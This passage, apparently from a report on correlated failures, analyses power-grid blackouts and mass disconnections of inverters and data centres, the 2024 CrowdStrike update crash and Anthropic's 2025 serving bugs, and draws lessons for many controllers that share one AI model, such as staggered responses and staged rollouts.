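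South Australia had separated from Victoria in a similar way three times before, each time after trouble at two units of the coal-fired Northern Power Station.

| Date | Generation lost first (MW) | Inertia (GW·s) | Start of frequency fall to separation (s) | Demand cut off (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Dec 1999 | 520 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 1,130 |
| 8 March 2004 | 480 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 650 |
| 14 March 2005 | 465 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 580 |
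| 28 Sept 2016 | 456 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1,826 (all) |

The initial losses were about the same size, and the interconnector tripped every time, even when the state had nearly four times as much inertia as in 2016. But in the first three cases the frequency fell slowly enough for load shedding to keep the power on in part of the state. AEMO regards low inertia as the main difference between those events and the blackout.

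More inertia might not have prevented the 2016 blackout. Load shedding could have removed about 60% of demand, leaving roughly 800 MW. The gas units, the remaining wind farms and the second connection to Victoria had been supplying about 820 MW just before the separation, so the margin would have been small. AEMO doubted that the wind farms would have stayed connected to such a weak grid, and judged that the state would probably have blacked out even if the frequency had fallen more slowly.

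Shedding customers faster would not have solved the problem. When a large share of demand disappears suddenly, the voltage jumps, and generators may then disconnect to avoid damage. AEMO simulated a scheme that acted immediately after the separation, found that it could not stabilise the state's grid, and concluded that preventing the separation was the better aim.

AEMO's simulations also suggest that the separation was avoidable. AEMO removed the wind farms' response to repeated dips from its model and kept the three damaged lines out of service. It then added the loss of a fourth line, which the storm damaged only after the blackout, and a further 200 MW drop in wind output from turbines shutting down in high wind. South Australia stayed connected to Victoria in every case. AEMO's models had not included the dip limit before the blackout, but AEMO had since corrected them against recordings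 of the event. It could not rule out a later blackout caused by the storm.

On this evidence, the wind farms' shutdown caused the separation, and low inertia left little chance of recovering from it. AEMO addressed the shutdown by having the dip limits raised. It addressed low inertia separately, by requiring a minimum number of spinning generators and restricting the flow through Heywood so that losing the interconnector alone would change the frequency by at most 3 Hz per second. With 3 GW·s of inertia, that limit would allow a flow of about 360 MW according to the swing equation, well below the 510 MW flowing on the afternoon of the blackout.

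### Spain and Portugal: voltage out of control

The 2025 failure began with excessively high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle and does no net work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises their voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose.

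PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* describes two periods in the half-hour before the blackout when power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators stopped the swings by following an agreed procedure, but this reduced the power on some lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range at that point, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the panel that investigated the blackout.

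The swings had also made the voltage too low at times, so operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. By 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest manually, and the grid collapsed before they could.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar plants disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plants disconnect in Badajoz |
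| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the final collapse at 12:33:24. The three groups of plants in the table had been producing 2,010 MW. Spain went on to lose 25,638 MW of demand, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, so the plants' output was equal to about 8% of that loss. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

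The first loss occurred when a transformer tripped and cut off the generators behind it. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose. Other plants then reached their upper voltage limits and disconnected, which removed more absorption and raised the voltage further.

Most plants did little to break this loop. Many wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. For example, a solar park that absorbs 10 units of reactive power while producing 100 MW would absorb only 5 units after cutting production to 50 MW, even if the voltage were already too high. Some plants changed their output so quickly that they affected voltage much as switching a piece of grid equipment would.

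Conventional plants were supposed to control the voltage, but ENTSO-E found their support ineffective. The rules required the plants to follow a reactive power target at least 75% of the time but did not specify how they should respond to fast changes. A plant that missed the target faced no financial consequence.

Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants would disconnect. Many plants had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

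One inverter company reported that generators below 1 MW, such as household solar panels, had also tripped. Homes and businesses then drew more power from the main grid, which left some lines carrying less power and raised their voltage again. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists operators' poor ability to monitor such small plants among the root causes, along with voltage control and protection settings.

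Automatic load shedding operated in both Spain and Portugal. Disconnecting customers counters falling frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Load shedding was the right remedy in South Australia but came too late. In Spain, it could not have fixed the original voltage problem however fast it acted.

### Matching behaviour in Spain

Spain's wind and solar plants also behaved alike, but mainly because of a rule. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that renewable plants can help control voltage. Spain had not required this, so owners had not set their plants up to do it. The Spanish grid operator had noticed the gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. Wind farms, solar panels and solar thermal plants use quite different equipment, but they all followed the same rule, so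 buying from more manufacturers would not have helped.

The failures also spread differently. In South Australia, the storm caused voltage dips at all the wind farms. One farm's shutdown did not cause the next, so the other eight would have shut down even if Hallett had kept running. This common-cause failure was followed by a cascade when the interconnector tripped. In Spain, each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants, so the cascade began with the first losses. Keeping the 355 MW in Granada connected might have saved many of the other plants.

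It is harder to establish how many Spanish plants had the same trip settings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel had great difficulty obtaining good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes a caveat in the final report that data on some of the early trips were still missing. In South Australia, AEMO could compare the dip count with the limit at almost every wind farm, which makes its explanation convincing.

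### How inertia got the blame

The blackout quickly raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable power and its plan to close nuclear plants, according to a Euronews report by Maturana and Blackburn (2026). The government and some experts denied that these policies had exposed the grid to a blackout. Low inertia was a ready explanation, and Dulal and colleagues cited the blackout as a warning in their paper on California.

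The expert panel tested this explanation and found, as quoted by UKERC, that even much higher inertia would not have stopped the peninsula from falling out of sync with the rest of Europe. By contrast, Power Magazine reports simulations in which a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. An expert interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain also concluded that voltage explains more of the event than inertia alone. Inertia may have affected how fast the frequency fell in the last few seconds, but by then the grid had lost thousands of megawatts of generation and its voltage was out of control.

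Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already denied that inertia was the problem. It said that inertia that day was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, and it blamed certain power plants for not controlling voltage as the regulations required. Red Eléctrica is an interested party, because it ran the grid that failed and had chosen the plants that were meant to support the voltage. Its figure is also weaker evidence than the panel's simulations, because the recommended level could itself be too low.

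The panel also had some connection to the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from the Spanish regulator among the panel's 49 members, though its two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout did not affect. The panel agreed with Red Eléctrica about inertia but did not clear it of all blame. For example, the reactors were switched manually, which was a weakness in how the grid itself operated.

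Inertia and voltage control are easy to confuse because the same machines often provide both. When a conventional plant shuts down, the grid loses the plant's spinning mass and its ability to absorb reactive power. A study that found more blackouts on grids with little inertia could therefore be measuring the effect of poor voltage control. A synchronous condenser, which provides both, might have helped in south-west Spain by absorbing reactive power, but a flywheel that added only inertia would have done little.

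An investigator could make the same mistake with AI. If a hundred controllers that share a model fail together, the shared model will be the obvious suspect, as low inertia was in Spain. But the cause might be a faulty data feed or a rule that every operator had to follow, in which case controllers running different models would have failed too. An investigator can check by rerunning the event with one thing changed. AEMO reran the South Australian blackout without the wind farms' shutdown, and the European panel reran the 2025 blackout with more inertia. For AI controllers, this would mean feeding the recorded inputs to a different model. The test would have to replay the whole sequence in order, because a failure can depend on accumulated events. In South Australia, each voltage dip was harmless by itself, and the turbines shut down because of the number of dips.

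## Generators and data centres that switched off together because their settings matched

South Australia's wind farms shut down because many turbines applied the same rule during the same storm, not because inertia was low. A rule copied into many devices is therefore a closer parallel to a shared AI model than low inertia is. Solar plants in California and data centres in Virginia have also switched off together because their settings matched.

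### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California reached a group of high-voltage lines and caused 15 short circuits, all of which circuit breakers cleared as designed. One short circuit, at 11:45, lasted about 42 milliseconds but caused the grid to lose 1,178 MW of solar power, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). The solar plants' inverters had stopped supplying power for three reasons, even though the breakers had not disconnected any of the plants.

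| What the inverters did | Power lost (MW, rounded) |
|---|---|
| Calculated a frequency below 57 Hz and tripped | 700 |
| Paused because the voltage was below 90% of normal | 450 |
| Tripped on excess current from the panels' side | 100 |

The lowest frequency recorded on the western grid was 59.867 Hz, nowhere near 57 Hz. The loss of the solar power itself caused this small dip.

The inverters miscalculated because of how they measure. An inverter follows the grid's voltage wave with a control called a phase-locked loop, and works out the frequency from how quickly the wave moves through its cycle. When a short circuit shifts the wave, the loop may mistake the shift for a change of speed. The size of the error is roughly

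false change in frequency = (shift in degrees / 360) / measuring time in seconds

If the wave slips back by 18 degrees, a twentieth of a cycle, a device that measures frequency over one cycle (a sixtieth of a second) calculates 57 Hz instead of 60 Hz. A device that measures over half a second calculates 59.9 Hz. The Californian inverters measured almost instantly, tripped within 10 milliseconds of calculating 57 Hz or less, and stayed off for about five minutes.

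Manufacturers confirmed this by playing recordings of the short circuit back into their inverters, which was possible because substations had recorded the wave in fine detail. One inverter model calculated a frequency far below the true one and very close to its 57 Hz trip setting.

### One standard, ten manufacturers

NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), a set of webinar slides, describes data from 26 solar sites with inverters from ten manufacturers. Only one manufacturer's inverters gave false frequency readings, so the variety of suppliers limited the largest part of the loss.

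But the decision to trip at 57 Hz came from a misreading that was common in the industry. A NERC standard, PRC-024-2, defines how far frequency and voltage can stray before a generator may disconnect. For the western grid, its table has the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 Hz. NERC meant that a generator was allowed to trip at that point to protect itself, but many manufacturers thought it had to. The 700 MW loss therefore required both this misreading and one company's flawed measuring method in the same device.

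The 450 MW loss involved a setting on most installed inverters that made them stop supplying current whenever the voltage was below 90% or above 110% of normal. They resumed when the voltage recovered, but some took about two minutes to return to full output.

Certification helps explain why so many inverters were alike. US electrical rules required solar developers to install inverters with a certificate based on a standard for small generators on local lines. Engineers had once wanted small generators to disconnect quickly after a fault so that they would not keep an isolated stretch of line live. Manufacturers used the same standard to set the defaults for large plants on the main grid, where disconnecting quickly is usually harmful. A developer who bought from several manufacturers could still end up with the same defaults. AI models from different providers might likewise become alike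 if they all had to pass the same test.

Blue Cut was not unusual. Once engineers knew what to look for, they counted eleven short circuits between August 2016 and May 2017 after which solar plants cut their output, by between 30 and 1,178 MW each time.

The frequency error was easy to correct. The manufacturer agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency, about 120 times as long as the short circuit had lasted. A NERC alert in June 2017 showed that more than 6,200 MW of solar plants had the flaw, 37% of the inverter capacity that owners reported. By October the manufacturer had changed over 97% of its inverters on California's main grid. Shared software was an advantage here because one company could write one correction for thousands of devices.

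The voltage setting was harder to change. At least one manufacturer said that 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement before they could keep supplying current when voltage fell below 90% of normal. Some other inverters were made by companies that no longer existed.

### The Canyon 2 fire

The correction had its first big test on 9 October 2017, when the Canyon 2 fire caused two short circuits near Anaheim Hills, east of Los Angeles. Solar output fell by 682 MW after the first, at 12:12:16, and by 937 MW after the second, at 12:14:30. The *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), by NERC and the western grid's reliability body, WECC, found that no inverter tripped on frequency this time. Most of those that tripped did so because of very short voltage spikes.

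PRC-024-2 lists an instantaneous trip at 120% of normal voltage. Protective relays normally compare such a limit with a smoothed measurement, but many inverters compared it with raw samples. In one recording, the voltage was above 120% for 1.3 milliseconds, less than a tenth of a cycle, which was long enough to cause a trip. Some inverters responded by opening a circuit breaker, which takes at least two or three cycles, so the spike was over before the breaker could protect anything from it.

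Every owner who answered the investigators' questions had based the voltage settings on the standard's curve, without first asking how much the equipment could tolerate. Some still read "may trip" as "must trip" four months after NERC published its clarification. A smaller group of inverters, all from one manufacturer, tripped because current flowed backwards towards the panels. They needed a manual reset and were off for 81 minutes on average.

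The repair worked, but the grid still lost about as much power as before because the inverters shared several flaws and Blue Cut had exposed only one. Anyone who corrects a shared AI model after a failure should expect it to have other flaws that could cause another one, at least until they have tested it on inputs unlike those that caused the first failure.

#### A possible explanation for the odd reading of 2017

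The most extreme reading in the Californian frequency record is 1,139 millihertz per second, measured at a single recorder. The table by Dulal and colleagues dates it to 9 October 2017 at 12:14, the same minute as the second Canyon 2 short circuit. It is fairly safe to infer that they are the same event. The losses are also close, at 973 MW in one source and 937 MW in the other. The difference could be a separate estimate or two swapped digits.

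The match strengthens the suspicion that a short circuit distorted the reading, and a small distortion would have been enough. At the recorded rate, frequency changes by 0.114 Hz in a tenth of a second. By the formula above, a recorder that calculates frequency over that interval would register the same change if the voltage wave shifted by only four degrees.

Distortion is a weaker explanation for that day's grid-wide rate of 104 millihertz per second, because the shift in the wave becomes smaller with distance from the fault. The 937 MW figure for the loss may instead be too low. It comes from instruments that sampled once every four seconds, so it mostly leaves out inverters that paused and recovered between samples. If the western grid stored 860 GW·s, the figure Dulal and colleagues inferred for December 2018, that rate would require a loss of about 3,000 MW. California had 9,179 MW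 of solar power running at the time, so a brief loss of that size is conceivable.

Under either explanation, the inertia inferred for that day, 280 GW·s, would be too low, and the most dramatic figure in the record would be evidence more about inverter software than about inertia.

### It kept happening

Investigators have continued to find similar losses, and since 2024 some of the largest have been losses of demand.

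| Date | Place | Lost (MW) | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024 | California | 1,046 | Solar and wind |
| 12 May 2024 | PacifiCorp's eastern grid | 532 | Solar |
| 20 May 2024 | California | 698 | Mostly wind and batteries |
| 15 June 2024 | California | 934 | Solar, wind and batteries |
| 10 July 2024 | Virginia | about 1,500 | Data centres |
| 17 February 2025 | Virginia | about 1,500 | Data centres |
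| 22 July 2026 | Virginia | about 3,800 | Data centres |

The first four cases come from *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025), by CAISO (California's grid operator), NERC, and WECC. In each case, protection cleared the initial fault normally, and between 8 and 37 plants then reduced their output. The investigators did not publish a cause for every plant, so it is unclear how much of each loss came from matching settings and how much from unrelated weaknesses.

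They reported one event that bears directly on shared software. Plants tripped even though their owners had corrected the settings, because a later firmware update had restored the old ones. The owners apparently had not known that the update would do this. The recommendation was that owners should understand and approve every change to such software, which is sensible but difficult for a solar company that relies on the manufacturer's engineers.

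Incentives also slow repairs. After a disturbance at Odessa, Texas, one manufacturer told investigators that it would update plants only on request. NERC found in 2023 that fewer than a third of the inverter settings owners reported were based on what the equipment could tolerate. WECC then asked 77 plants in the West to widen their settings voluntarily, and 87% had replied by October 2024.

In July 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approved a binding standard that requires inverters to ride through disturbances. Owners can apply for an exemption if their hardware cannot comply (FERC, 2025). A revised version passed its final industry vote on 7 August 2026 (Henry, 2026, *August 2026 NERC Update*), almost ten years after Blue Cut.

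### Three dips in a minute

The July 2024 event in Virginia was nearly a mirror image of the South Australian one. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a lasting short circuit. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Each time, the voltage nearby dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

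About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that their own controls had moved the computers to backup power, and that no utility equipment had disconnected the data centres.

A data centre normally runs on batteries during a short dip and returns to the grid within moments. Many of the Virginia sites also had a control that counted dips. Typically, three dips within a minute made a site switch to its backup supply until someone reconnected it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. The six dips in Virginia came at 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW left the grid at once and did not return for hours.

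Some sites had a few large battery systems, others had thousands of small ones in the computer racks, and others used flywheels with diesel engines. The counting control could work with either kind of battery system, so different hardware still responded to the third dip together. These were ordinary power controls, and any AI models running on the sites' computers played no part in the response.

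For a single data centre the rule is reasonable, because a third dip suggests that the supply is unreliable, and the owner has backup power and valuable machines to protect. The trouble comes when data centres using hundreds of megawatts all follow it at the same instant. The grid's automatic equipment also contributed. Each round of attempts to restore the line added at most two dips, so a pause of more than a minute between rounds would have kept a one-minute counter below three. NERC advised grid companies to consider such demand when they set up automatic reclosing.

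In 2024 the effects on the grid were mild. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and the voltage rose to 107% of normal before operators brought it down by disconnecting equipment that was raising it.

The event of 22 July 2026 was larger and developed differently. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reported that a 230-kilovolt line failed at 7:56 a.m. and that protection equipment correctly disconnected it. Data centres using 2,970 MW then switched to backup power. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. (These figures total more than the net loss of about 3,800 MW, perhaps because some demand had already returned.) The first group disconnected because of a common cause, and the second in a cascade like the one in Spain.

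PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, against an allowance of 30, and reported no significant effect on reliability. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) describes a frequency spike that recorders registered across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America. A grid of that size can absorb a loss of 3,800 MW, but a small one like South Australia's, which was using less than half that much in total before its blackout, could not. The losses in Virginia are growing, though, and Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, compared the problem directly to the one with wind and solar inverters, whose settings also made them disconnect during minor disturbances.

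### What the rules now require

NERC could not order the data centres to change their settings, because its standards do not apply to them, so it has worked through the companies that run and plan the grid. In September 2025 it issued recommendations, and the replies led it to go further. NERC (2026) noted that planning studies had not predicted the losses of demand. Similarly, in South Australia, the wind farms' simulation models had left out the dip limit.

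On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its most serious type of alert, with seven "essential actions" in areas such as modelling data, monitoring and protection. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by 3 August. But they face no penalty for not carrying out the actions, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

On 16 July, the federal regulator's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (FERC, 2026) gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit a first set of binding standards for "computational loads", meaning the demand of servers, storage and networking equipment. The largest loss yet happened six days after the order. The draft standards passed their final vote by mid-October and would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts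 or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

None of this yet requires a data centre to stay connected through a short dip. PJM expects the first standards to leave out minimum ride-through requirements and a second set to include them in 2027. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has already adopted voltage and frequency ride-through rules for large computing sites, and limits on how fast they may return. Henry reports that a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as the starting point for the rest of the continent.

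A common ride-through rule would make the sites more alike. That is an improvement if the rule is good, but any mistake in the rule would be everywhere, as the misunderstanding about 57 Hz was.

### Spreading the responses out

Another remedy is to leave the software identical but make the devices act at different points or at different times.

Small solar systems in Germany shared a setting that could have caused a blackout. Under technical rules from about 2005, they had to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. The rule did no harm while solar power was scarce. By 2011, however, the rule applied to well over 10 GW of panels, and continental Europe kept only about 3 GW of fast reserve to cover a sudden loss. A modest rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected several times as much power as the reserve could replace.

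Germany's System Stability Ordinance of July 2012 required a retrofit of roughly 315,000 solar systems larger than 10 kilowatts, in stages up to the end of 2014. New inverters already had to reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40% for each further hertz. Older inverters that were unable to do this could use fixed cut-off points instead, spread between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz.

Suppose 13 GW of solar power is running when a grid's supply suddenly exceeds demand by 2 GW, and nothing else responds.

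| Setting | Solar power removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All disconnect at 50.2 Hz | 13 GW | Shortage of 11 GW |
| 1 GW disconnects at each of 13 points from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz | 2 GW | Frequency stops rising at 50.4 Hz |
| All reduce output gradually above 50.2 Hz | 2 GW | Frequency stops rising just below 50.6 Hz |

With staggered cut-off points, the inverters all run the same program and differ only in the frequency at which they disconnect. The first two groups to disconnect remove the surplus power, so the frequency never reaches the third group's limit. With the gradual response, the inverters share the same settings too, and the result is still safe. Identical devices are therefore dangerous here mainly when their response is all or nothing. By this reasoning, an AI controller that adjusts output gradually would be less of a worry than one that decides whether to shut a plant down.

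Many electric-car owners in Britain pay less for power after a set hour, and their chargers could all start at that moment. A typical home charger draws about 7 kW, so a million of them would add 7 GW. To spread out this demand, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 have since June 2022 required new home and workplace chargers in Great Britain to apply a random delay, by default up to ten minutes, which owners can override. With the delays, the same million chargers would add roughly 12 MW each second, which power plants can match much more easily. The delay inconveniences drivers very little, since most cars are parked all night.

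Staggering the responses of a group of devices keeps them from all switching off only if each response weakens the signal that triggers the next. In Germany, a solar system that disconnects lowers the frequency and so protects the others. In Virginia in 2026, each data centre that disconnected raised the voltage for those that remained, so different voltage limits might only have slowed the disconnections. A random delay is also useless when the response cannot wait, as in South Australia, where load shedding had about a quarter of a second to act.

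Staggering trip points doesn't correct a false reading, but waiting can. At Blue Cut, the inverter in the replay test calculated a frequency very close to 57 Hz, so varied trip points might have kept some of the 700 MW online. The five-second wait was a better fix, even though every inverter received the same one, because the false reading disappeared long before the wait ended. The device has to measure again after waiting and before it acts, or it will make the same mistake five seconds later.

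An operator could add random delays to controllers that share an AI model, without changing the model or knowing what is wrong with it. In the earlier example, 100 controllers shut down 5 GW of solar and battery plants before the governors could respond. If each controller waited for a random time of up to ten minutes, a 50 MW plant would shut down every six seconds on average. The governors could compensate as long as their plants had power to spare. If the input stayed the same and nobody intervened, all 5 GW would still be offline after ten minutes, but operators would have several minutes to notice the pattern and override the remaining controllers.

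## Faults delivered by software: the CrowdStrike update of 2024 and Claude's degraded answers in 2025

A disturbance on a power grid takes time to spread and often weakens with distance, and inertia gives other equipment a few seconds to respond. A faulty software file arrives unchanged on every machine that downloads it, however distant.

On 19 July 2024, a file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had a less visible failure in August and September 2025. Some users received noticeably worse answers, while most requests were unaffected.

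### The twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the program, which include the sensor's AI models, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. It sends out small files of detection rules separately and faster, so that sensors can look for a new kind of attack without new code. A file of ordinary detection rules caused the crashes, so this was not an AI failure.

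Part of the fault had been on customers' machines since 28 February, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new type of rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm while every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard matches anything and the sensor did not need to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of values, which crashed Windows.

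Several checks had missed the mismatch. The program that validated new rules checked them against the definition, which wrongly specified 21 inputs. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A stress test in March used a single test rule, and CrowdStrike did not repeat it for later rules. Four earlier rules had worked, which added to the company's confidence. Nobody had tested the combination that failed, just as nobody was known to have tested a wind turbine with six voltage dips in two minutes.

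CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. It went live in the early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. A machine anywhere in the world was at risk if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor and was online during that time. Mac and Linux machines were not affected.

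Withdrawing the file kept other machines from crashing but did not repair those that already had. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably on a wired network because it would connect sooner. If that failed, someone had to start Windows in a restricted mode and delete the file, and might need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, SecurityWeek reported. By 29 July, ten days after the file's 78-minute release, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

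### Less than one per cent of Windows machines

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them were in aviation, healthcare and banking, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure* (2024). Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run critical services.

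Both descriptions can be true. Suppose a country has a million Windows machines, and 10,000 of them run hospital wards, bank branches and airport desks. If the faulty file crashes 80% of those 10,000 machines and 0.1% of the others, it crashes 8,990 in total. That is 0.9% of the country's machines, but 80% of the critical ones.

The critical machines have little weight in the national figure, just as Scotland has little weight in Britain's average frequency. The concentration probably arose because organisations with the most to lose from an attack have the most reason to pay for protection. Microsoft gave no breakdown by sector, so its estimate does not show how strong the concentration was.

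### Claude's worst hour

Anthropic's failure more closely resembles the Californian frequency record. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs, none in the models.

| What went wrong | Began | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers produced stray characters and code errors | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
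| Servers sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 to 12 September |

The first bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers increased the number misdirected, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

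Some users got bad answers repeatedly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server. Suppose that 1,000 users send 50 messages each and that 0.8% of the messages, 400 in all, go to the wrong server. If each message is routed independently, about 330 users get at least one bad answer, and most of those get only one. If the routing is completely sticky, eight users get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get none. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, so even in the worst hour, the users who were stuck were probably affected more than the 16% average suggests.

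This is much like a region whose frequency falls faster than the grid's average, with a group of servers in place of the region. But the gap lasts much longer. On a grid, neighbouring regions soon pull a region's frequency back towards their own. The working servers had no such effect on the faulty ones, and the routing bug ran for 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

Anthropic tested its changes and normally released them to a small group first. But its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a test task. The results were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing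 change.

Customers who reached the same models through other companies were largely unaffected. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the stray characters appeared only on Anthropic's own service. So controllers can share a model without sharing every fault. This complicates the replay test for AI failures drawn from the two blackouts. An investigator who fed the recorded inputs to a different company's model would have got good answers and might have blamed Claude's training. Running the same Claude model on another platform would have pointed to the servers as the cause.

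All these figures come from Anthropic, but the company had little reason to exaggerate them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode the following spring, when the company's evaluations again did not at first catch the effects of three separate changes. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful. An instruction added on 16 April to keep answers short made Claude worse at programming.

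Anthropic reversed or fixed the changes after 34, 15 and 4 days. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one of them. The decline seemed far larger to some customers. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

### A delay that someone has to design

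The inertia of spinning generators automatically slows changes in a grid's frequency, but developers have to add their own delay to software updates. In a staged rollout, they release a change to a few systems first and continue only if nothing goes wrong. Version pinning lets customers stay on a chosen version until they are ready to move, and a rollback returns systems to the earlier version.

Suppose 100,000 controllers run on one AI model. The developer sends an update to 1% of them at first, to 10% after one hour, to 50% after two hours, and to all of them after three. Staff need 20 minutes to notice a failure and stop the release.

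| Fault in the update | Failures if all receive it at once | Failures in the staged rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers fail on installation | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Controllers fail 2.5 hours after installation | 100,000 | 1,000, if rollback is quick |
| Controllers fail on a rare input that first arrives months later | up to 100,000 | up to 100,000 |

In the second case, 50,000 controllers have the update by the time staff stop the release. Only the first 1,000 have failed, and staff have 40 minutes to roll back the next 9,000 before those fail too. They have an hour longer than that to roll back the other 40,000.

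The first stage of a release has to last longer than the developer takes to notice trouble. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines it affected, and had still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, only about 85,000 machines would have been affected. If the first stage had lasted only an hour, the file would have gone out to the second group before CrowdStrike withdrew it. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing its rule files in stages, waiting after each one to collect data on how the machines are running.

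CrowdStrike had sent these files to everyone at once because a rule that detects a new attack protects a computer only after it arrives. The developer of a shared AI model would face the same choice between updating everyone at once and updating in stages when correcting a dangerous flaw, because the last controllers to receive the correction would keep the flaw longest.

Pinning a version protects only against changes to the pinned part. CrowdStrike's customers could keep their sensors one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting did not apply to rule files. Running a slightly older sensor version would probably not have avoided the mismatch either, since it had been in released versions for nearly five months. Likewise, a customer who kept using Sonnet 4 in August 2025 had the same model, but the routing and server settings changed.

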